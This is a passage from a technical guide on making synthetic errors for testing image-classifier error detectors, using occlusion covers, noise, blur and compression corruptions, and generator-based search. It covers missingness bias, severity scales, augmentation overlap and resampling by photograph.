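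The effect of texture also depends on the network. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called IRUO from video frames showing 23 classes of object. They tested 14 models on real occlusion and on five synthetic kinds: black, white, noisy and zebra-striped boxes, and pasted objects. With up to half the object hidden, changing the boxes from white to zebra-striped lowered the accuracy of one vision transformer, DeiT, from 85.4% to 70.8%, but that of another, Swin-B, only from 88.3% to 87.0%.

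Accuracy also depends on whether the cover is solid or scattered. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) put grey covers on photographs of 18 types of vehicle and tested networks trained to match images with text. With 80% of the image covered, one network's accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points under vertical bars and by 60.2 points under thin streaks that imitated rain.

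Scattered covers seem to be harder for networks than for people. Kassaw and colleagues compared Swin-B with human volunteers on images covered by regular patterns of blocks. The network fell further behind people when the blocks were at most 4 pixels wide than when they were 8 or 16. The researchers suggest that small blocks cover part of nearly every patch a transformer processes, whereas larger blocks leave some patches uncovered. Scattered covers could therefore produce errors on objects that people still recognise. They are suitable if fences, leaves or snow will partly block the camera's view, but otherwise they may cause failures that never occur in use.

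### Choosing the covered share from an accuracy curve

To decide how much to cover, the evaluator measures accuracy at a series of covered shares. If $a(s)$ is the fraction of the initially correct images that the classifier still gets right with share $s$ covered, the number of synthetic errors is

$$E(s) = 9{,}970 \times (1 - a(s))$$

The figures below are invented, but they show the calculation.

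| Covered share | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still correct | 99.8% | 99.3% | 98.1% | 95.4% | 89.6% |
| Synthetic errors | 20 | 70 | 189 | 459 | 1,037 |

To find the share that should give 300 errors, the evaluator draws a straight line between the error counts at 30% and 40%, which gives about 34%. The evaluator then covers 34% of every image and counts the errors. Van Woerden and colleagues used steps of 5% and covered exactly the stated share of each image. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which looks for systematic errors in classifiers of dog breeds and military vehicles, uses 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. In the invented example, the number of errors would jump from 70 at 20% to 459 at 40%.

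The evaluator should cover the same share of every image, and should fix that share before calculating any detector's scores. Otherwise it would be easy to pick a share that favours a particular detector. A fixed share produces both narrow and clear failures, whereas enlarging the cover on each image until the classifier fails would produce only errors just past the point of failure. A fixed share also leaves 9,670 covered images that the classifier gets right. A detector that flags those as well is probably reacting to the cover and not to the mistake.

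Covering a fixed share of the image can hide different shares of different objects. A cover over 34% of the image may hide all of one small bird and none of another. With outlines of the objects, the evaluator can measure the hidden share of each object directly, as Kassaw and colleagues did, and set aside images in which hardly any of the object remains visible.

An evaluator can also reach the target by using a lighter cover several times in different random positions. In the example, five rounds at 20% would give about 350 errors, but many would come from the same photographs, as happens when an evaluator pools several training runs. If the same 70 photographs failed each time, and a detector's results on different versions of the same photograph had a correlation of 0.5, the 350 errors would provide about as much information as 117 independent ones. This may still be acceptable because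 the images look closer to normal.

### Why accurate classifiers need heavier covers

An accurate classifier often has several clues to an image's class and doesn't need all of them. The table shows part of the results on IRUO, as percentages of images classified correctly. In the occluded images, up to half of the object is hidden.

| Network | No occlusion | Real occlusion | Black boxes | Zebra-striped boxes | Pasted objects |
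|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 75.5 | 60.9 | 70.7 | 66.8 | 59.3 |
| ViT | 80.0 | 65.9 | 36.7 | 36.3 | 37.6 |
| DeiT | 86.2 | 72.9 | 86.2 | 70.8 | 84.2 |
| Swin-B | 89.1 | 75.1 | 88.2 | 87.0 | 85.5 |

Black boxes did not lower DeiT's accuracy, and they lowered Swin-B's by less than one percentage point. The accuracy of VGG-16, an older and weaker network, fell by nearly five points. To get many errors from DeiT and Swin-B with black boxes, an evaluator would have to hide more than half the object. Hiding that much reduced their accuracy to between 75% and 79%.

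More accurate classifiers are not always more resistant to covering. ViT was more accurate than VGG-16 on uncovered images but did far worse under every synthetic cover. Van Woerden and colleagues also found that training only the last layer of a network on vehicle photographs raised its accuracy on uncovered images from 55.6% to 88.0%. Averaged across all levels of simulated snow, however, the network kept only 36% of its uncovered accuracy, down from 54% before the training. Training on covered images probably increases resistance. Fong and Vedaldi found that ResNet-50, a fairly strong network, benefited most from training copies with half their area covered, while the much weaker AlexNet did best with 10% covered. Evaluators should therefore check whether the classifier was trained on covered images, because such a classifier may need heavier covers to fail.

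Covering too much of an image is a problem because people must still be able to recognize the object. On a digit test, where 99.7% accuracy is realistic, covering the left side of an 8 can leave a shape that looks like a 3. Predicting "3" is then reasonable, and it is unfair to count it as an error because the label is 8.

Kassaw and colleagues measured how real occlusion affects people. They recruited 20 volunteers, who each classified 200 of 552 images, and excluded two with unusually poor results. The best network was Swin-B with Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images.

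| | No occlusion | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| Swin-B | 91.8% | 82.6% | 74.4% |

From the first column to the last, people's accuracy fell by 14.7 percentage points and the best network's fell by 16.8. If people and the network failed on the same images, nearly all of the network's additional errors would be on images that people could not identify either. We cannot tell from the averages how much the failures overlapped, so the evaluator still needs people to check the labels of the covered images. Each level also had only 184 images, too few to measure gaps of two or three points precisely.

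With artificial images, researchers can know exactly when the class has become uncertain. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) uses computer-generated birds whose class depends only on the variants of five parts, such as the beak and tail. In one test set, 42% of the images lacked at least one part. A classifier that identified every visible part correctly would have been right on only 72% of the images, compared with 96% when no parts had been removed.

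### Missingness bias

A cover can also cause errors because its appearance is unfamiliar to the network. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this effect missingness bias. It is most severe in convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, which apply small filters at every position in the image. These networks cannot skip a position, so the evaluator has to fill the covered area with some colour. The filters then respond to the edges of the cover as they would to edges in the scene. If the covers are square patches, their edges form a grid, which resembles classes such as crossword puzzles. The grid seems to count as evidence for those classes, while the covers hide some of the evidence for the correct one.

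Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. With half of each image covered at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the changed predictions were largely unrelated to the picture, judging by their distance from the original predictions in a hierarchy of English words. The predictions changed quickly even when the least informative patches were covered first, so lost information was probably not the main cause.

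They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size, removing the tokens of the covered patches so that the transformer had no black squares to respond to. The transformer kept most of its predictions with large parts of the image missing, and when a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. In one example, the transformer's prediction changed from flatworm to sea slug, while ResNet-50 predicted jigsaw puzzle, crossword puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black.

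Using a different colour does not solve the problem, as the results were similar with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the covered area reduced the bias, but people could roughly recognise the class even when the whole image was blurred, so blur hides too little to count as a cover. Very large patches also reduced the bias, but they are more likely to hide the whole object. Retraining ResNet-50 with half of the patches blacked out removed much of the bias, but produced a different classifier from the one the evaluator wanted to test.

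Dropping tokens leaves the classifier unchanged, but it works only for transformers, and no camera produces an image with missing tokens. The method is more useful as a comparison. If a transformer fails when a patch is black but not when that patch's token is missing, the error probably comes from the black patch rather than the loss of the content it covers.

Transformers are not immune when the covers remain in the image. Jain and colleagues found much less bias in a transformer with blacked-out patches than in ResNet-50. However, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out patches of brain scans and found that a transformer drifted towards the answer "healthy", even with the tumour still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on covered and uncovered images. If these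 frequencies are $q_k$ and $p_k$ for class $k$, the bias is

$$D = \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

$D$ is zero if the frequencies are the same. When errors are rare, it can be misleadingly small because most predictions are unchanged. Suppose that a test has ten equally common classes and that all 300 synthetic errors go to one of them. Over all 9,970 images, $D$ is only 0.005. If $q_k$ includes only the 300 errors, $D$ is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. The evaluator should therefore look at the errors separately, and a list of the most common wrong answers may be enough to reveal a problem.

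Sridhar and colleagues largely removed the bias without retraining the network. They trained a linear function of the logits so that the corrected prediction on a covered image matched the original prediction on the uncovered one. For ten classes, the function has only 110 parameters. An evaluator could fit this function on other images and apply it to the synthetic errors, but should not correct the classifier under test. If the function corrects most of the errors, the covers were probably shifting the outputs in a consistent direction, and much of the information needed for the right answer was still there.

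### How covered images distort a detector test

Missingness bias is likely to favour detectors that measure distance in feature space. If a classifier labels a bird with black patches as a crossword puzzle, the image's features may still be far from those of real crossword puzzles, which would make the error easy for a distance-based detector to flag. Real errors are more often between similar classes, such as two species of finch, whose features lie close together. The detector could therefore do much better on the covered images than it would in use.

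The effect on MSP is harder to predict, because covering part of an image can make a classifier either less confident or confidently wrong. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) shows both effects in models that locate objects in images. OWLv2's confidence tended to fall as other objects hid the target, with a correlation of 0.45 between confidence and visibility. Grounding DINO's confidence had zero correlation with visibility and stayed high while the model pointed at the wrong place. *CAPTURe* (2025) likewise reports that a model that answers questions about images can be overconfident when counting partly hidden objects.

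Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that ordinary image classifiers give unreliable probabilities when part of the image is masked. They correct this by dividing the logits by a temperature before applying softmax, with a separate temperature for each range of the fraction masked. A higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme but does not change the predicted class. An evaluator can also compare the best temperatures for covered and uncovered images. If the temperature for covered images is higher, covering has made the classifier overconfident, and a threshold chosen on uncovered images will accept more errors than expected.

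Images that no longer show their class distort the test in another way. Suppose covering part of an image leaves two classes equally plausible and the classifier picks one. It will be right about half the time, but nothing in the image distinguishes the correct guesses from the wrong ones. Even an excellent detector would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on such images, although flagging them all would be sensible. Ngo and colleagues therefore test these cases separately. They grey out part of the bird so that at least two classes remain possible, and count how often a model commits to one anyway.

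The evaluator also has to be careful when comparing results across different amounts of occlusion. *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency* (2026) tests a detector of errors in estimating an object's orientation. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, the detector's F1 score rose from 50% at low occlusion to above 95% at high occlusion. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged predictions that are wrong. The paper treats F1 as independent of how common failures are and concludes that the detector becomes more reliable with more occlusion.

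But precision, and therefore F1, depends on how common errors are. If a detector always flags 90% of errors and 5% of correct predictions, its F1 is 0.26 when 1% of predictions are wrong and 0.94 when 80% are wrong. Recall, the false-alarm rate and AUROC don't depend on how common errors are, so they are better for comparing results across different covered shares.

### Synthetic and real occlusion compared

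Kassaw and colleagues also asked whether synthetic covers rank classifiers in the same order as real occlusion. They trained all 14 models on unoccluded images and ranked them by accuracy under each of the six types of occlusion. They then used the Friedman test to measure how well the rankings agreed. With $n$ types of occlusion, $k$ models and an average rank of $\bar{r}_j$ for model $j$, the test statistic is

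$$Q = \frac{12n}{k(k+1)} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left(\bar{r}_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

$Q$ would be about 13 if the rankings were random and 78 if all six were identical. It was 71.0 with up to half the object hidden and 65.5 with more than half hidden. Random rankings would produce values this high less than once in a hundred million trials. They concluded that synthetic occlusion is a reasonable substitute for real occlusion when comparing models.

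This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Rejecting random rankings only shows that some models tend to rank above others, which is unsurprising when the models range from VGG-16 to Swin-B. It does not show that synthetic and real occlusion are equivalent. The test also treats real occlusion the same as each synthetic type. Of the 15 pairs of occlusion types, 10 are between synthetic types, so $Q$ could be high even if the ranking on real images agreed less well with the rest.

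When up to half the object was hidden, ViT ranked eighth of 14 models on real occlusion but last on all five types of synthetic occlusion. An evaluator who tested only with synthetic occlusion would have rejected ViT in favour of models that do worse on real occlusion.

Based on the published ranks, unoccluded images were more informative for choosing a classifier than most of the synthetic covers. The ranking of models on unoccluded images has a correlation of 0.98 with their ranking on real occlusion when up to half the object is hidden. The synthetic covers reach only 0.71 to 0.88, with zebra-striped boxes the lowest. When more than half is hidden, black boxes do slightly better than unoccluded images (0.95 against 0.93), but the other covers do worse.

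The accuracies differed as well as the ranks. Swin-B scored 88.2% under black boxes and 75.1% under real occlusion, though up to half the object was hidden in both sets. The real occlusions came from different video frames, which may explain some of the gap. In a crowded scene, for example, a similar animal may stand in front of the target, which a black box does not imitate.

Finally, the study ranked classifiers, while an evaluator of error detectors keeps the classifier fixed and compares detectors. Synthetic covers could rank the 14 classifiers in the same order as real occlusions do and still reverse the order of MSP and a distance-based detector. An evaluator could test this directly with the IRUO images by scoring several detectors on the real and synthetic occlusions and comparing the two rankings.

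## Making errors with noise, blur, weather and compression

Noise, blur, fog and compression degrade a whole image, whereas a cover hides only part of it. A program can imitate these faults at any strength. Each imitated fault is called a corruption, and its strength on a fixed scale is called its severity. As with covers, the evaluator applies corruptions to the 9,970 correctly classified test images and counts the new errors.

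### The standard suites

Most evaluators start from ImageNet-C, a set of degraded copies of ImageNet's validation photographs introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It has 15 types of corruption in four families.

| Family | Types | Some of the causes they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Poor light, bit errors |
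| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Bad focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Enlarging a small image, saving it as a small file |

Each type has five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. Where possible, the corruption varies between images at the same severity; for example, no two photographs get the same fog. CIFAR-10-C is a companion suite made from the CIFAR-10 test images.

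Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruption types, because a classifier trained on them will look more robust than it is. They supply four more types for development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens and changes in colour saturation. An evaluator can use these to try out a procedure before running it on the main 15.

### What the severity scale changes

Gaussian noise adds a random number to every colour value of every pixel. If $x$ is a value between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and $z$ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution, the corrupted value is

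$$x' = \min\bigl(1,\ \max(0,\ x + \sigma z)\bigr)$$

Severity changes only $\sigma$. At severity 1 on ImageNet-sized images, $\sigma$ is 0.08 and a mid-grey area becomes slightly grainy. At severity 5, $\sigma$ is 0.38 and about 19% of the values in that area are clipped to 0 or 1, losing information that no filter could recover.

Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels in a disk around it. For a disk $D_r$ of radius $r$, containing $|D_r|$ pixels,

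$$x'(u,v) = \frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(a,b) \in D_r} x(u+a,\ v+b), \qquad D_r = \{(a,b) : a^2 + b^2 \le r^2\}$$

The program also slightly softens the edge of the disk. Higher severity mainly increases the disk's radius. On large images, each pixel becomes the average of 29 pixels at severity 1 and 317 at severity 5.

The table gives the settings in YAMLE, a software library with code adapted from the original suite.

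| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise $\sigma$, large images | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian noise $\sigma$, 32-pixel images | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Defocus radius, large images | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Defocus radius, 32-pixel images | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| JPEG quality, large images | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| JPEG quality, 32-pixel images | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |

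The same severity number therefore means different things in the two suites. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C is weaker than severity 2 in ImageNet-C. In CIFAR-10-C, the defocus disk contains a single pixel at severities 1 to 3, so all the blur comes from the disk's softened edge. Within one corruption, the scale may not measure a single quantity. For colour saturation, severities 1 and 2 reduce the colour, while severities 3 to 5 increase it.

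Image size also affects how strong a corruption is outside the suites. A blur with a radius of 10 pixels spreads each point over about 9% of the width of a 224-pixel image, but less than 1% of the width of a 2,240-pixel one. Shrinking an image after adding noise weakens the noise, because averaging blocks of 10 × 10 pixels reduces $\sigma$ to about a tenth. Evaluators should apply each corruption at the stage where the fault arises, which for sensor noise is before any resizing.

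File format can also affect the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the noisy images have slight compression damage. If the clean images in a test were not compressed in the same way, a detector might tell them apart from the corrupted images by their compression marks.

### Some corruptions cause far more errors than others

Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, ran a fixed ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They applied all 15 corruption types to each photograph at severities 1, 3 and 5, which produced 45,000 images. The error rate ranged from 24.7% for brightness at severity 1 to 93.0% for impulse noise at severity 5.

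If an evaluator pooled equal numbers of images from those two versions, the images with impulse noise would account for 79% of the errors but only 9% of the correct predictions. A detector that recognised only impulse noise would then have an AUROC of 0.85.

The number of errors also depends on the dataset and the classifier. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, tested detectors on clean and corrupted images from four datasets. Corruption lowered accuracy from 96% to 74% on handwritten digits and from 74% to 50% on ImageNet. On traffic signs it fell only from 81% to 79%, and on CIFAR-10 it stayed at 82%.

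Their digit results also show that corruption can push the false-alarm rate far above its target. They chose thresholds on clean images, aiming for a rate of about 10%. With MSP, the detector accepted only 48% of the predictions on corrupted digits, and 96% of those were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 93% of the errors but also 38% of the correct predictions, nearly four times the target rate. Reporting only the recall would hide this increase.

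Strong current networks still misclassify enough corrupted images to test an error detector. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the features of large pretrained networks. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10 and three corruptions from CIFAR-10-C, for networks with 307 million parameters.

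| Network | Clean | Contrast | Motion blur | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 87.5 | 88.4 |
| DINOv2 | 99.0 | 96.1 | 87.4 | 85.3 |
| AIMv2 | 98.1 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 76.2 |
| ViT | 94.9 | 90.2 | 79.5 | 74.5 |

DINOv3 was the most robust to ImageNet-C of the networks compared in *DINOv3* (2025), but motion blur still raised its errors from 120 to 1,250 per 10,000 images. AIMv2 was nearly as accurate as DINOv3 on clean images but made about twice as many errors with speckle noise. Clean accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict how many errors a corruption will cause. Error rates also depend on the corruption's severity and on whether the linear classifier was trained on clean or corrupted images, so evaluators should measure them on their own classifier.

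### Choosing types and severities

An evaluator who wants 300 synthetic errors needs the classifier to get only 3% of the 9,970 images wrong. Many corruptions easily exceed that error rate, so the evaluator can be selective and use mild severities.

*Know What You do Not Know* (2025), which tests the stated confidence of models that answer questions about images, keeps three of the 15 types. Gaussian noise represents all the noise types because their effects are very similar. Defocus blur represents the blurs because motion and zoom blur might change the meaning of a picture. JPEG compression is included because it is so common in practice. The right choice depends on the task, however. Motion blur is common in traffic camera images and is unlikely to change what a photograph of a lorry shows. Elastic distortion is riskier on handwritten digits, because bending a stroke can turn one digit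 into another.

The test should not include multiple corruption types that cause much the same failures. If Gaussian, shot and impulse noise do, for example, including all three gives that kind of failure three times the weight.

Severity 5 of ImageNet-C is often too strong. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severity range as "negligible to pulverizing", and *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models, leaves out severity 5 because it often obscures the object. *SwordBench* also found that only Gaussian and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across the networks it tested. Using only those two corruptions would be the easiest way to get errors, but the evaluation would then test detectors only on noise.

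As with covers, the evaluator can measure accuracy at each severity and use the mildest setting that gives enough errors. If severity 2 gives too few errors and severity 3 far too many, the evaluator can choose a level between them. For example, a noise level of $\sigma = 0.15$ is as valid as the published 0.12 or 0.18, provided the evaluator reports it and fixes it before scoring any detector.

### When training included similar alterations

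Developers often alter training images at random to make a classifier more robust, a practice called data augmentation. If the alterations resemble the test corruptions, the classifier makes fewer errors at each severity. The evaluator may then raise the severity until the images become unreadable, or collect errors from only the few corruption types that differ from the training alterations. A detector that appears to work well on corruptions similar to those alterations may also do worse on other types.

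This can happen even when the exact test corruptions are left out of training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations, none of which included motion blur. Classifiers trained with geometric changes, such as shifts, did much better on motion blur than a classifier trained on clean images. Colour changes did not help. The training procedure sometimes overlaid several shifted copies of an image, which looked like a blur.

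To measure such resemblances, they describe each alteration $t$ by the average change it causes in a network's features, $f(t)$. The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption $c$ is then the distance from the corruption's average to the *nearest* of many sampled augmentations:

$$d = \min_{a}\ \bigl\| f(a) - \overline{f(c)} \bigr\|$$

They use the nearest sample because a few relevant training examples can be enough to keep error low. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, error on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training images had that noise. Across 512 augmentation schemes, a smaller distance generally went with a lower error. The rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Brightness was an exception.

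Mintun and colleagues then built a second suite from corruptions unlike the originals and matched its overall difficulty to that of the first suite for a classifier with ordinary training. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 |

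AugMix, which blends several common alterations, helped a great deal on the new suite, but less than on CIFAR-10-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, did better than AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C but worse on the new suite.

Augmentation also changes how good an error detector appears to be. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers to resist small deliberate alterations, using four kinds of augmentation. For one training method, TRADES-EMFF, changing from basic augmentation to AutoAugment raised accuracy on corrupted images from 76.0% to 81.4% and lowered AUGRC, the average share of predictions that are both wrong and accepted, from 6.8% to 4.6%. According to the formula linking AUGRC to accuracy and AUROC, higher accuracy accounts for roughly four-fifths of that fall, and better ranking of the errors accounts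 for the rest. Comparing only the two AUGRC figures would therefore overstate how much the detector improved.

It is harder to know which images a pretrained network was trained on. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, and easily found pictures with the noise, blur and compression of ImageNet-C. They argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar conditions for networks trained on such collections. Their replacement uses six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures or pasting patches over it. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the replacement is about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

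That suite suits their purpose but is a poor source of realistic errors. One of its distortions turns a photograph into a mosaic, which no ordinary camera does. They also set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance. The best networks matched or beat the best of their 19 human volunteers, so many of the resulting errors will be on images that people cannot identify either.

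An evaluator can keep a corruption that the classifier was trained on if it will occur in use. If a road camera produces motion blur and the classifier has learned to handle it, the test should use the few errors that remain. The overlap with training becomes a problem when the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about other conditions, so the evaluator should list the training augmentations and report results separately for corruptions that resemble them and those that do not.

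### Resampling by photograph

Applying all 75 corruptions to the 9,970 correctly classified photographs would produce 747,750 images, but many would be versions of the same photograph. The classifier may misclassify a photograph of a small, partly shadowed bird under noise, blur and fog, and a detector that misses one of those errors will probably miss the others.

Suppose that a classifier misclassifies 15 corrupted versions of each of 200 photographs, giving 3,000 errors, and that a detector flags 90% of them. If the errors were independent, the 95% interval for recall would be 88.9% to 91.1%. If the correlation between the detector's results on two versions of the same photograph is 0.5, the formula for pooled training runs shows that the 3,000 errors are equivalent to only 375 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 87% to 93%. Adding more versions would hardly narrow it, because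 at this correlation 200 photographs can never be equivalent to more than 400 independent errors.

The evaluator does not need to know the correlation, because resampling whole photographs accounts for it. The steps for the running example are as follows.

1. Draw 9,970 photographs at random from the 9,970, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each photograph drawn, include all of its versions with their failure labels and detector scores. Include them twice if the photograph came up twice.
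3. Compute each detector's recall or AUROC on the resulting set, and the difference between the detectors.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the test also includes clean versions, each stays in the same group as the corrupted versions of its photograph. The layout of CIFAR-10-C makes this grouping easy. Each file starts with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 and ends with the same images at severity 5, according to the data record *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). If the severities are in order, photograph $i$ at severity $s$ is in position $10{,}000(s-1) + i$.

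Movahhedrad and colleagues resampled by photograph in this way 2,000 times. They also kept all versions of a photograph together when they split the images into sets for choosing and confirming comparisons. Otherwise, a detector or threshold fitted on a foggy version of a photograph could be tested on a blurred version of the same photograph.

When a few hundred errors are enough, the evaluator can avoid the problem by applying only one corruption to each photograph. With six types, each type would be applied to about 1,660 randomly chosen photographs. If the severity is set so that the classifier mislabels 3% of them, that gives about 50 errors per type and 300 in all, each from a different photograph.

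Neither method accounts for uncertainty from the choice of corruptions. Mintun and colleagues point out that 15 types are a tiny sample of all possible corruptions. An interval computed by resampling photographs applies only to those types at the severities tested, and a new type could give a result well outside it.

### Corruptions designed for one domain

A general corruption suite such as ImageNet-C may be a poor starting point for microscope slides. In digital pathology, a scanner photographs a stained slice of tissue or a smear of cells, and a classifier checks the image for signs of disease. ImageNet-C includes snow and frost, which do not occur in a slide scanner, but has no corruption for an air bubble under the glass.

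In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022) chose nine faults by going through the stages of slide preparation and scanning.

- **Slide:** air bubbles, and marks from the pens that pathologists use to outline regions.
- **Colour:** changes in brightness, saturation and hue, which vary with the stain, the scanner and the age of the slide.
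- **Focus and movement:** defocus blur from an inaccurate autofocus, and motion blur from a sample that moves during exposure.
- **Storage:** JPEG compression, and pixelation from enlarging an image scanned at lower magnification.

They applied each corruption at five severities to images of lymph nodes and cervical cells. The error rate rose to between 1.8 and 2.8 times its value on clean images, depending on the network. On the lymph node images, most networks had error rates below 20% with pen marks, while the rates were above 30% with defocus blur.

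Experts checked 135 corrupted images from each dataset. They judged 127 of the lymph node images and 130 of the cervical images likely to occur in practice, and could still recognise 118 of the lymph node images and 127 of the cervical ones. The suite is therefore fairly realistic, although each set of 135 came from only three original images.

Experts could not recognise 17 of the lymph node images, or 13%, so the labels for such images may be unreliable. If the same share of the whole dataset were unrecognisable and ResNet-18 guessed at random on those images, it would get half of them wrong, because the task has two classes. That alone would raise its error rate by about 5 percentage points, more than a third of the actual rise from 11.1% to 24.8%.

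Zhang and colleagues also measured whether confidence falls as severity rises, by comparing pairs of versions of the same image. Between 35% and 55% of the pairs were in the wrong order, where random confidence would give 50%. These misordered pairs don't necessarily harm an error detector, since confidence need not fall while the prediction stays right. But they show that a detector based on MSP can't reliably detect that a slide is out of focus.

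For classifiers of cervical cells, errors on the corrupted images predicted errors at new hospitals better than errors on clean images, with a correlation of 0.45 against −0.02. The study did not include a general suite for comparison, so it does not show how much of this came from tailoring the faults to pathology. The stronger argument for tailoring is that a test should reflect how often each fault occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions at their real-world frequency, but a standard suite gives every type and severity equal weight. If one slide in 50 is out of focus and one in 5,000 has a bubble, equal weights give bubbles far too much influence on the result.

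An evaluator can get a better list from the device's rejected scans, repeat photographs and service records, which show which faults occur and roughly how often. The evaluator can also measure how strong the faults are. Photographing a plain grey card in the dimmest light in which the camera will be used gives a value for $\sigma$, and photographing a small bright point at the limits of the focus range gives the blur radius. If the noisiest usable images have $\sigma = 0.05$, even severity 1 noise in ImageNet-C is stronger than any noise the classifier will have to handle.

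## Making errors with image generators and targeted search

Covers and corruptions damage an image in ways the evaluator chooses beforehand. An image generator can change an image's content, such as the slant of a handwritten digit or the room behind a teddy bear, and a search program can look for the changes that make the classifier fail. Software engineers call a program that does both a test input generator.

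Most of these programs search the generator's latent space. A point in this space is a list of about a hundred to more than 16,000 numbers, which the generator turns into an image. Nearby points usually produce similar images. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into such points and rebuild them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to turn random points into images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, often guided by a text prompt. According to *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025), generators can produce realistic images that differ greatly from the original dataset, but the quality depends heavily on the generator and its training data.

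### One search, step by step

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same search with all three kinds of generator. Suppose it starts from a handwritten 4, to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.97 for "4" and 0.02 for "9". If $y$ is the expected class, the search tries to minimise

$$f(x) = p_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x)$$

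For the starting image, $f$ is 0.95. It is zero when another class ties with "4" and negative when the classifier gives a different answer.

1. Check that the classifier gets the starting image right, and discard the image if not.
2. Make 25 copies of its latent point $z$ and shift each one at random, to $z + \delta\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a list of draws from the standard normal distribution and $\delta$ is the step size.
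3. Turn the 25 points into images, run the classifier on them and compute $f$ for each.
4. If any $f$ is negative, stop and return the image with the lowest value.
5. Otherwise, keep the 10 points with the lowest $f$. Double $\delta$ if the best value has not changed since the last round, and reset it if it has.
6. Make 15 new points, each from the first part of one kept point and the last part of another, plus random noise. Limit every number to the range seen in the generator's training, and return to step 3, for at most 250 rounds.

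In the example, the best $f$ might fall from 0.95 to 0.60, then 0.21, and finally −0.04, at which point the classifier gives 0.51 to "9" and 0.47 to "4".

The objective does not measure what the image shows, so a search that gradually turns the 4 into a genuine 9 also reaches a negative $f$, even though the classifier is then right and the label is wrong. With a VAE, the search at least starts from a test image with a known label, whereas with the other two generators it starts from a generated image whose label is only the class that the program requested.

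### How many of the errors are usable

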